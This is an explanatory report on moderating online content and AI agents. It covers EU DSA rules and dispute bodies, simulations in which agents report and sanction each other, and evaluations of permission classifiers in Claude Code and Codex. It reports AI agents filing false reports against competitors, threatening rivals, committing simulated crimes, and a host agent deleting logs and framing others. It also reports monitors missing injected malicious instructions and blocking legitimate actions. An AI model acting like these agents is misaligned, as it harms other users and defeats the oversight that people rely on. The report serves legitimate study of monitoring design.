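This standard suits a person who watches each video and decides whether to complain, but it fits software poorly because software holds no beliefs. In its first opinion, the court suggested that an algorithm might be a good-faith way to consider fair use, but it removed that passage when it amended the opinion in 2016. A penalty for failing to take reasonable care would also apply to senders that never check their software's results.

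Few uploaders have lost enough money to justify a lawsuit. YouTube and Google, not the people whose pages had disappeared, sued the Minecraft extortionist and the T-shirt sellers. The statute also barely applies to Content ID, which handles nearly all copyright actions on YouTube under the company's own rules.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA makes the platform responsible for its enforcement, whoever wrote the software. Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that platforms used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population are supervised mainly by the European Commission, and smaller ones mainly by national authorities. The Commission can fine these largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

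Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". Very large platforms must break these down by official EU language, which could reveal a gap like the one Wikimedia found between its language editions. But the article doesn't specify what to divide the errors by, so a platform can still choose whether to report its false positive rate or its wrong-action share.

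Article 17 entitles users to a statement of reasons when a platform removes their content or suspends their account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal. An EU user whom Meta accused of child exploitation without identifying a post could complain under this article. The article also protects people who report others, because the platform should reveal their identity only where strictly necessary.

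Users have at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. Article 20 bars the platform from deciding these appeals by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise them. But it sets no minimum time for a review, so a reviewer who approves the software's recommendation after a few seconds might satisfy the wording. Even so, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms had reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested, or nearly 50 million.

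Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to suspend the processing of reports from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. The same rule applies to appeals. Suspension is quicker than a lawsuit and doesn't require proof of what the sender knew. It would not have stopped the T-shirt sellers for long, because they had at least 65 accounts.

Enforcement of the Act has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and Meta's commitments became binding on 30 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta now has four months to let users reach its tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

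### Outside dispute bodies win cases but not compliance

A user who disagrees with a platform can also go to one of eleven certified dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, which is based in Dublin and covers several large social networks, has the largest published caseload. The table gives its decisions for April 2025 to March 2026, from its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Type of decision | Number | Platform overturned |
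|---|---|---|
| Reviewed: removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reviewed: content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Reviewed: suspended accounts | Under 150 | 35% |
| All reviewed decisions | 2,907 | 59% |
| Platform supplied no content | 7,378 | 100%, by default |
| All decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user without seeing it. The overall 88% therefore mostly reflects platforms' failure to supply content. The 59% is more informative, but about three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them. Only the cases about removed content and suspended accounts concerned alleged over-enforcement, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in roughly half of those.

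The most recent figures cover October 2025 to September 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes and a reversal rate of 74% where the centre could review the content. This rate doesn't necessarily mean platforms had become less accurate. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found a breach in 86% of the reported scams that platforms had left up. The centre began taking such cases only in December 2025, so they probably raised the overall reversal rate. Campaign groups also submit hundreds of disputes at once, often about the clearest violations they can find.

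Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights. The bodies' decisions aren't binding. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

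Platforms therefore lose little by withholding evidence. The centre received over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Google supplied two of more than 850 items the centre requested. When a platform withholds evidence, the user wins by default, but the platform can ignore the result, and nobody learns whether the suspension was right. The centre also doesn't take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which excludes many of the people affected by the Instagram bans.

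The fees for dispute bodies are another problem. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, object that platforms pay the fee whether they win or lose, which in their view rewards the bodies for handling many cases rather than handling them well. A fee owed either way also gives a platform no financial reason to be right in any particular case. In the maze experiment, hosts paid only when they lost, and they became more accurate on easy mazes. But a dispute body that earned money only when users won would have a reason to favour them, so any penalty for a losing platform should go to the user or a common fund. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers, lists fees as one of five problem areas, along with eligibility, the exchange of case information,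 telling users that the bodies exist, and carrying out decisions.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

Even a platform that obeys every appeal decision can keep repeating the same mistake. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show officers beating someone with batons. Meta removed it 16 months later because a human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a matching bank, a store of images that Meta's software looks for and removes wherever they appear.

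According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision on the case, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won. Meta still left the image in the bank, so the software kept removing it from other people's posts. Meta deleted the image from the bank only after the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta review an entry when a high proportion of appeals against its removals succeed, and that it publish error rates for its banks.

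A few appeals would have been enough to identify a suspect entry. If reviewers mistakenly grant one in ten appeals against correct entries, the first three appeals would all succeed for only one correct entry in 1,000. An operator could suspend any entry whose first three appeals succeed until someone has checked it. Policing agents that share a list of forbidden actions or dangerous accounts would need the same safeguard, and whoever corrects the list must also notify every agent that has copied it.

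### Identity, logs and liability for agents

Existing law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who can owe damages, so someone else has to be held responsible for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice to a customer. Developers may also be held responsible, along with the companies that use their models. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

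These rules help only if the injured party can find the company behind the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty a "legal attribution gap". Common technical standards can already establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent register that would tie every agent to at least one identified legal person. Software would check each action against machine-readable legal terms before the agent carried it out, and revoking the agent's authority would work as a legal off switch. The paper lists testing the proposal in practice among the open questions.

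Part of the identity check already exists in law. Article 30 of the DSA requires most online marketplaces that serve consumers to collect the names, addresses and identity documents of the businesses selling there. A marketplace would therefore often know the seller behind an agent, though not necessarily which agent acted or who had instructed it. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, if several people can direct one bot, each edit must name the person who ordered it, and the bot must verify that person's identity in a way that is hard to fake. An operator could adopt this rule for agents now, without waiting for a public register.

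Several proposals also include tamper-evident logs. In a common design, each entry carries a short code, called a hash, calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so an outsider who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect whether an operator has rewritten the history of a disputed block. The log can't prove that an entry was true when the agent wrote it, as CyberBot II's false summaries show, or that the agent recorded everything it did. Both the policing agent and the agent it blocks should therefore keep logs that a reviewer can compare. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but many policing agents probably won't count as high-risk, and the Act doesn't specifically require the logs to be tamper-evident.

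Another unsettled question is whether the company using an agent should face strict liability, which means paying for harm without proof that it was careless. Under strict liability, victims would not have to show what went wrong inside a model. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may avoid using agents at all if they can't trace or insure the risk.

The kinds of error that liability covers matter just as much for policing agents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't require proof of carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A person harmed because a defective policing agent missed a violation might have a claim, while a small business that lost a week's orders to a wrongful block would not. That imbalance would push operators towards blocking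 too much, as with the website host that pays for unlawful posts but gains little from lawful ones. A marketplace could correct it by promising owners, in their contracts, a fixed payment for each block that a reviewer finds wrong.

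## Simulations in which AI agents report and sanction each other

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when they can report one another, which the evidence from Wikipedia, YouTube and Meta doesn't show. The tests take place in small simulated markets and towns where all the participants are AI agents. The researchers choose which agents are likely to break the rules and can read every action afterwards, so they can count false reports and wrongful removals that would go unnoticed on a real website.

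### Competing for votes, users and fish

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses three competitive games. In the first, each agent markets a product on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In the second, two chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a lake that holds 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round, and the remaining fish reproduce. If fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and no agent can earn anything more.

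A game lasts up to 15 rounds and has 4 to 64 agents. Its rules come from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards and the United Nations code for responsible fishing. Any agent can report another, and an agent that is out of the game stops earning.

Half the agents in each game were misaligned. In some games, the researchers created these agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games, and they trained the honest agents on good advice and secure code. In other games, they used prompts to make agents misaligned. The first prompt was an instruction to win at all costs, the second added a hint that getting rivals removed would help, and the third was an explicit instruction to file false reports. A separate language model judged which agents had broken the rules. Its verdicts matched a stronger model's for 81% to 89% of agents, and most of its errors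 were missed violations.

### False reports without any training in them

At first, any report removed its target without a check. In the marketing and chatbot games, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed mostly false reports, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as misaligned ones. One agent decided to report another because the other's product "seems to be a direct competitor to mine". A few also threatened rivals or asked other agents to report someone. The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with a different base model.

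Nothing in the training mentioned reports, but in the chatbot game the researchers told all agents to consider how to improve their position on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. They added this reminder because agents had rarely reported anyone in early trials. It may have made false reports more common in that game, but it can't fully explain them, because honest agents received it too and a smaller share of their reports were false.

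In the fishing game, the same kind of misaligned agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. In the other two games, removing any rival leaves more votes or users for everyone else, whether or not the rival behaved well. In the fishing game, an agent that overfishes threatens everyone's income, so the others benefit from removing that agent in particular.

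Violations don't seem to have been more common in the lake simulation than in the chatbot game, since the judge flagged about 55% of agents in the lake and 56% in the chatbot game. Agents in the lake could see one another's catches, which made overfishing easier to spot. But agents prompted to win at all costs could see the catches too, and they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

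A marketplace operator can reduce false reports by changing what a reporter gains. If a removed seller's orders go straight to its rivals, the rivals have the same motive as the people who filed false takedown notices against competing T-shirt shops. The operator could hold the orders until it has confirmed the report.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

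1. Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. Checked has a very small language model look at the accused agent's last three rounds and the reporter's reason. It removes the agent only if this checker finds a clear violation.
3. Backfire does the same, but also removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report.
4. RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports, and runs a check only when an accusation has enough reputation behind it.
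5. EscRepVote works like RepVote but lowers an agent's reputation more with each further false report.

RepVote calculates reputation as

(α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

where v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker confirmed and f is the number it rejected. The starting values are α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent has a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. Once that score reaches 2/3, the checker examines the accused, the system updates the reputation of everyone who contributed, and the score returns to zero. A single report from a new agent is enough to start a check, but an agent with a poor record must either persist or have support from others.

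A stricter formula replaces f with k × f, so each false report counts k times as much as a valid one. EscRepVote instead counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on, which adds up to k × f(f + 1)/2. The table shows the result for an agent with four valid and four false reports when k is 3.

| Weight of false reports | Reputation | Such reports needed to start a check |
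|---|---|---|
| Equal (RepVote) | 6/11 = 0.55 | 2 |
| Three times heavier | 6/19 = 0.32 | 3 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 6/37 = 0.16 | 5 |

The researchers analysed the middle formula only mathematically. All three formulas let an agent offset false reports with valid ones. An agent that filed 300 reports could keep its starting reputation of 2/3 with up to 100 false ones under equal weights, 42 under the heavier weight and 9 under the escalating weight.

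Escalation eventually harms honest agents too. An agent whose reports are wrong 5% of the time would have a reputation of about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. A game of 15 rounds is too short to show this. One remedy is to give old reports less weight. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) does this in a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. But this would also let a patient abuser regain its reputation.

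Another weakness is that a new agent starts with a reputation of 0.67, which is higher than that of an agent with four valid and four false reports under any of the formulas. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that agents can escape a bad record because their owners can easily reset or copy them. Under RepVote, an agent that had lost its reputation could improve its position by returning as a newcomer. The games had no newcomers, so they didn't test this. Johnson's protocol removes the advantage by giving newcomers the lowest voting weight and not letting them review others' work until they have a record, but this also makes it harder for honest newcomers to influence decisions.

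### Why punishing rejected reports can backfire

The next table shows how well each mechanism separated rule-breaking agents from compliant ones. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. A higher score means it removed more rule-breakers for each compliant agent it removed.

| Game and type of misaligned agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
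|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, bad training data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, prompt to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, order to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, bad training data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, prompt to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
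| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, order to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, bad training data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, prompt to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, order to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

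Even the very small checker helped, since Checked scored higher than Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and tied in the other. EscRepVote was the most dependable mechanism, coming first or second in 11 settings and never scoring below 1.77.

Backfire scored highest in five settings, and in all five the misaligned agents were given a hint or an order to abuse reports. Those agents sent many false reports, and each rejected report removed its sender. Backfire also had the worst single result, against agents trained on bad data in the chatbot game, where it did worse than random removal.

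Backfire removes an agent after one rejected report, even though honest agents sometimes misjudge a rival and the checker sometimes rejects a valid report. If an honest agent files one report a round and the checker rejects 5% of them, the agent has a 54% chance of being removed within 15 rounds. An agent that never reports anyone avoids this risk, so Backfire is hardest on the agents that help enforce the rules. Under EscRepVote, a rejected report only reduces the reporter's influence. The EU's Digital Services Act is similarly gradual with people who send unfounded reports.

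The scoring may make Backfire look somewhat worse than it is. The marketing game's rules cover advertisements but not false reports, so an agent that filed false reports but otherwise behaved well could count as compliant, and removing it could count as a mistake.

Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. When the researchers ran EscRepVote with four random starting points instead of eight, its score against agents trained on bad data in the marketing game was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The scores don't show how many rule-breakers were still active at the end. EscRepVote used less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, but in one it used 71% more.

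### Refusing an action or punishing it afterwards

Removal stops an agent from doing further harm in the game even if the agent learns nothing from it, while a milder penalty works only if the agent responds. Johnson argues that many agents don't remember past sanctions, so the system itself has to restrict what they can do. The protocol also distinguishes agents that malfunction from agents that act maliciously. But Johnson's simulation never used the sanctions, so it doesn't show whether they work.

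In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested sanctions in a rebuilt version of Emergence World, Emergence AI's simulation of a town where ten agents live, work and vote. In the original simulation, a town of agents running on xAI's Grok had turned violent and lost all ten agents within four days. The researchers wanted a worst case, so they used only Grok models.

Each agent took one turn per simulated hour and could use 39 tools, four of which were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. The system blocked these crimes in some runs and allowed them in others, where a victim or witness could report them. The researchers compared two ways to prove a report. With witness evidence, the chance of proof matched police results in the Australian state of New South Wales, which range from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other method, a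 signed record of every action proved who had done it, so any report of a real crime succeeded.

Signing actions did little by itself to reduce crime. In three runs of each kind, agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes without signatures and 8.7 with them, a small difference given how much the runs varied. The table shows the main comparison. Each row totals five runs, which lasted three simulated days when agents had to report at the police station and two when they could report from anywhere.

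| Place to report | Enforcement | Crimes | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station | None | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Police station | Sanctions, witness evidence | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Police station | Sanctions, signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Police station | Refusal in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anywhere | Sanctions, witness evidence | 154 | 50 | 21 |
| Anywhere | Sanctions, signed record | 118 | 39 | 36 |

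Refusal prevented every crime. Crime was at first higher with sanctions than with no enforcement. Few agents walked to the police station to report anything. Once they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witness evidence. Crime was lower with the signed record in four of the five matched pairs of runs.

In the runs that allowed reports from anywhere, one agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, a form of retaliation that Idowu and colleagues had predicted.

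This result does not show that sanctions can't deter AI agents. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and Anchor treated a report as more conflict in its reasoning. Intimidation also, on average, raised an agent's Influence, a score that affected its pay. Each act earned 80 points, and a proven report removed 210. Since agents reported only a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points even with the signed record, so even an agent that cared only about Influence would have carried on. The expected loss would have exceeded the gain only if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes.

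Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the lower crime rate under the signed record to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But the totals imply that Anchor's own crimes fell from 126 to 107, just over half of the total drop. Either drop could be due to chance, because crime varied greatly between runs. The researchers also truthfully told agents how likely a report was to succeed, and being told this may have affected the agents more than the evidence itself did.

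Sanctions did work in a simulation where agents were trying to make a profit. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI firms decided how much of several goods to produce. Without enforcement, the firms colluded severely in 50% of 90 runs, for example by dividing the market between them. A written ban made no reliable difference. When a separate program watched the market and applied penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. These penalties presumably affected something the firms were pursuing, whereas Anchor's profile gave it a reason to welcome trouble. An operator that relies on fines therefore needs to know what each agent is instructed to pursue.

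Refusal looks better in the town than it would in most real settings. The researchers defined a crime as the use of one of four tools, so a rule against those tools caught every crime and never blocked anything permitted. In a real setting, a policing agent that sees a file deletion has to work out whether the owner allowed it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how much legitimate work refusals would prevent. Agents can also switch offences. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, they used up the allowance for intimidation and turned to punching.

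### When the host cheats

In the town's first three studies, a single honest system decided which actions to refuse and which reports to accept. For the fourth, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. One organisation, which owned Anchor, also acted as host in some runs. It blocked forbidden actions, kept the only log and judged every report. While the host was honest, nobody committed a crime.

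The researchers then programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes and to delete those crimes from the log. Every four simulated hours, the host also had one of its agents falsely accuse an agent from another organisation. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes, and the host rejected all 42 genuine complaints about its agents. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

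The alternative was a record that all three organisations held and checked. An action went ahead only if every organisation other than the acting agent's own approved it. A report succeeded only if every organisation other than the accused's found the signed crime in its copy. When one organisation cheated in the same way as before, the two honest organisations refused all the crimes it tried to let through, and none of its 55 false reports succeeded.

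These results mostly follow from the design, as the researchers acknowledge. A host that controls the only log can change it, and one dishonest vote can't approve an action that needs two honest ones. The runs show that the system works as intended, but not how often real hosts would cheat.

The researchers expected victims to stop complaining once their reports failed. Instead, agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the crimes against them only rose from 11 to 21. YouTube's uploaders, by contrast, often give up after losing a dispute. None of the agents proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, but because they kept complaining, complaints from agents may remain a useful warning sign even when a host ignores them. An outside auditor comparing success rates by organisation would have seen one organisation win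 all 55 of its reports and all 42 complaints about its agents fail.

With the shared record, every other organisation must approve an action, so any one of them can block a competitor's legitimate work. The runs didn't test this weakness, because the cheating organisation treated the other two organisations' actions honestly. The other organisations could presumably prove from the shared rules that a refusal was wrong, but they would still need someone with the power to overrule it.

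The researchers have an interest in the outcome, because two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their plans before the main runs, reported all 79 runs and published the data, which makes selective reporting less likely. But no agent could attack the protocol itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by other researchers that also supports prevention. In a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

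### Monitors with measured errors

Gosmar and Dahl tested their sentinel, which monitors messages between agents, on 1,000 artificial messages, half of them attacks. With Google's Gemma 4 model, it caught 419 of the 500 attacks (84%) and flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages (11%). At those rates, if one message in 1,000 were an attack, about 99% of its flags would be wrong. The false positive rate might be lower in ordinary traffic, because the test included difficult harmless messages, such as quotations of attacks.

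Adding fixed keyword rules to Gemma 4 caught no more attacks and wrongly flagged another 27 messages. With Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 model, the rules and a check of the sender's behaviour together caught 59 attacks that the model had missed, but also raised 47 more false alarms.

The choice of threshold mattered even more for Qwen3. When Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, Qwen3's catch rate rose from 40% to 69% and its false positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. An operator who compared the two models at their default thresholds would have underestimated Qwen3.

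In a further test on whole conversations, the check of the sender's behaviour flagged 40 of 50 hostile ones, but also all 25 in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question. AI agents often retry a failed step, so a policing agent that treats repetition as a sign of bad intent would block a lot of ordinary work.

Papers on earlier prototypes often reported only successes. Tamang and Bora (2025), in *Enforcement Agents*, simulated six drones guarding a small area, one of which ignored intruders. An "enforcement agent" that noticed this could correct the bad drone. Without an enforcer, the drones failed to protect the area in all 30 runs. The paper reports success in 7.4% of runs with one enforcer and 26.7% with two, although its run-by-run log lists only one success in 30 (3.3%) with one enforcer. Two enforcers corrected the bad drone in 19 runs, but the drones protected the area in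 only 8. The paper doesn't report how often an enforcer interfered with a drone that was working properly.

### What simulated societies can show

Researchers can use a simulation to show that a failure is possible and to compare mechanisms under the same conditions. They can't use it to predict how often the failure would occur on a real marketplace, because they choose many of the conditions that determine the rate. In the original Emergence World, offenders gained nothing of value from crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues added a reward and, of the levels they tested in trial runs, chose the lowest that produced at least ten crimes a day, so the amount of crime in their town is partly a result of that choice.

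The share of misaligned agents is another such choice. Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of rule-breakers and 20% of compliant agents. If half of all agents break the rules, as roughly half did in two of Ye and Steinhardt's games, 25% of removed agents are compliant. If only 1% break the rules, 97% of removed agents are compliant. With fewer misaligned agents, there would probably be fewer false reports, so the 20% might fall, but the games don't show by how much.

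*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that simulations of human societies usually aim for believable conversation and consistent roles, which doesn't establish that the agents make decisions as people do. This objection is weaker when a simulation studies AI agents themselves. But the users who vote in the marketing and chatbot games are still imitations of people, and real customers might punish a deceptive advertisement even if no one reported it.

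Lack of variety is a more direct problem. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that language models tend to behave like an average person, which limits how well they represent a diverse society. All the agents in the simulated town ran on one Grok model, and each of Ye and Steinhardt's populations came from a single model family. A real marketplace would mix models from many companies, with different instructions and owners. The fishing game shows how much changing the incentives can alter the same model's behaviour.

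*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) separates exploratory uses of simulation from uses that require accurate predictions. Looking for ways to abuse a reporting system is exploratory, so simulation suits it. Setting the threshold at which a live policing agent blocks payments requires accurate predictions, so an operator should base that threshold on real traffic.

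Even an exploratory test needs several runs. The five runs with a cheating organisation and a shared record had identical rules, but the system refused 93 attempted crimes in one and between 4 and 14 in each of the others. An operator who had watched only one run could have concluded that the agents were fairly peaceful or extremely violent, depending on which one it was.

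## AI agents that already supervise other agents

The best evidence on agents that police other agents in real use comes from coding agents, whose developers have published error rates. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer many of a coding agent's permission requests in the user's place.

### Claude Code's classifier

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and tasks the agent hands to other agents. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it would have blocked. Anthropic tested an earlier version on three sets of actions.

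| Test set | Type of error | Quick judgement alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Violations missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Violations missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real violations, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out violations that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

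In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Content ID has a similar weakness with licences.

At these error rates, about 83% of the classifier's blocks would be mistakes if one action in 1,000 were a violation. But a mistaken block does little harm if the agent can carry on. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and instructions to look for a safer method rather than a way around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it refers the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is available. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions.

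The user can authorise some blocked actions, but the classifier is designed never to approve others, such as sending secrets to an outside site. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

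This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but developers might be more careful with their own systems than the testers were in an environment set up for the study. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic didn't publish a new false positive rate alongside the result.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they do in each. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

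One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. This figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so it can't establish that auto mode does useful work or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, although Anthropic treats it as evidence of both.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the internet. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a separate reviewing agent can decide whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method four times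 and stopped to ask the user three times.

In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. If the users were always right, its false positive rate was 0.9% of reviewed actions, or about 0.07% of all actions. But some users approve requests out of habit, so some refusals may have been correct. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from a different set of actions, so it can't be compared directly with either figure.

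The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by hidden malicious instructions in three categories of attack. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. This resembles an appeal, except that the same reviewer examines the action again. The reviewer considers the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. The default policy is public, and users and companies can change it.

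Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, each run ten times. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19% of the time without checks and 5.8% with the reviewer. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on recent Claude models without checks had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Codex's reviewer therefore stopped many attacks, but the test provides very little evidence of what Claude Code's classifier added. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

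### When the permission is missing

An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key defined what each agent was allowed to change. While the agents worked, their checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions outside those limits and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised ones. For each checker, the difference between how often it blocked unauthorised and authorised actions was too small to establish that it could tell them apart.

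The main reason is that the requests often left out limits on what the agent was allowed to do. One request was to delete old files linked to a range of tickets, but it omitted the rule that the agent could delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing permissions to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

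| Agent | Violations missed, original request | Violations missed, permissions stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, permissions stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the permissions reduced both kinds of error, which changing a threshold usually can't do. When the agents repeated the tasks with the permissions stated, none attempted an action outside the limits in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

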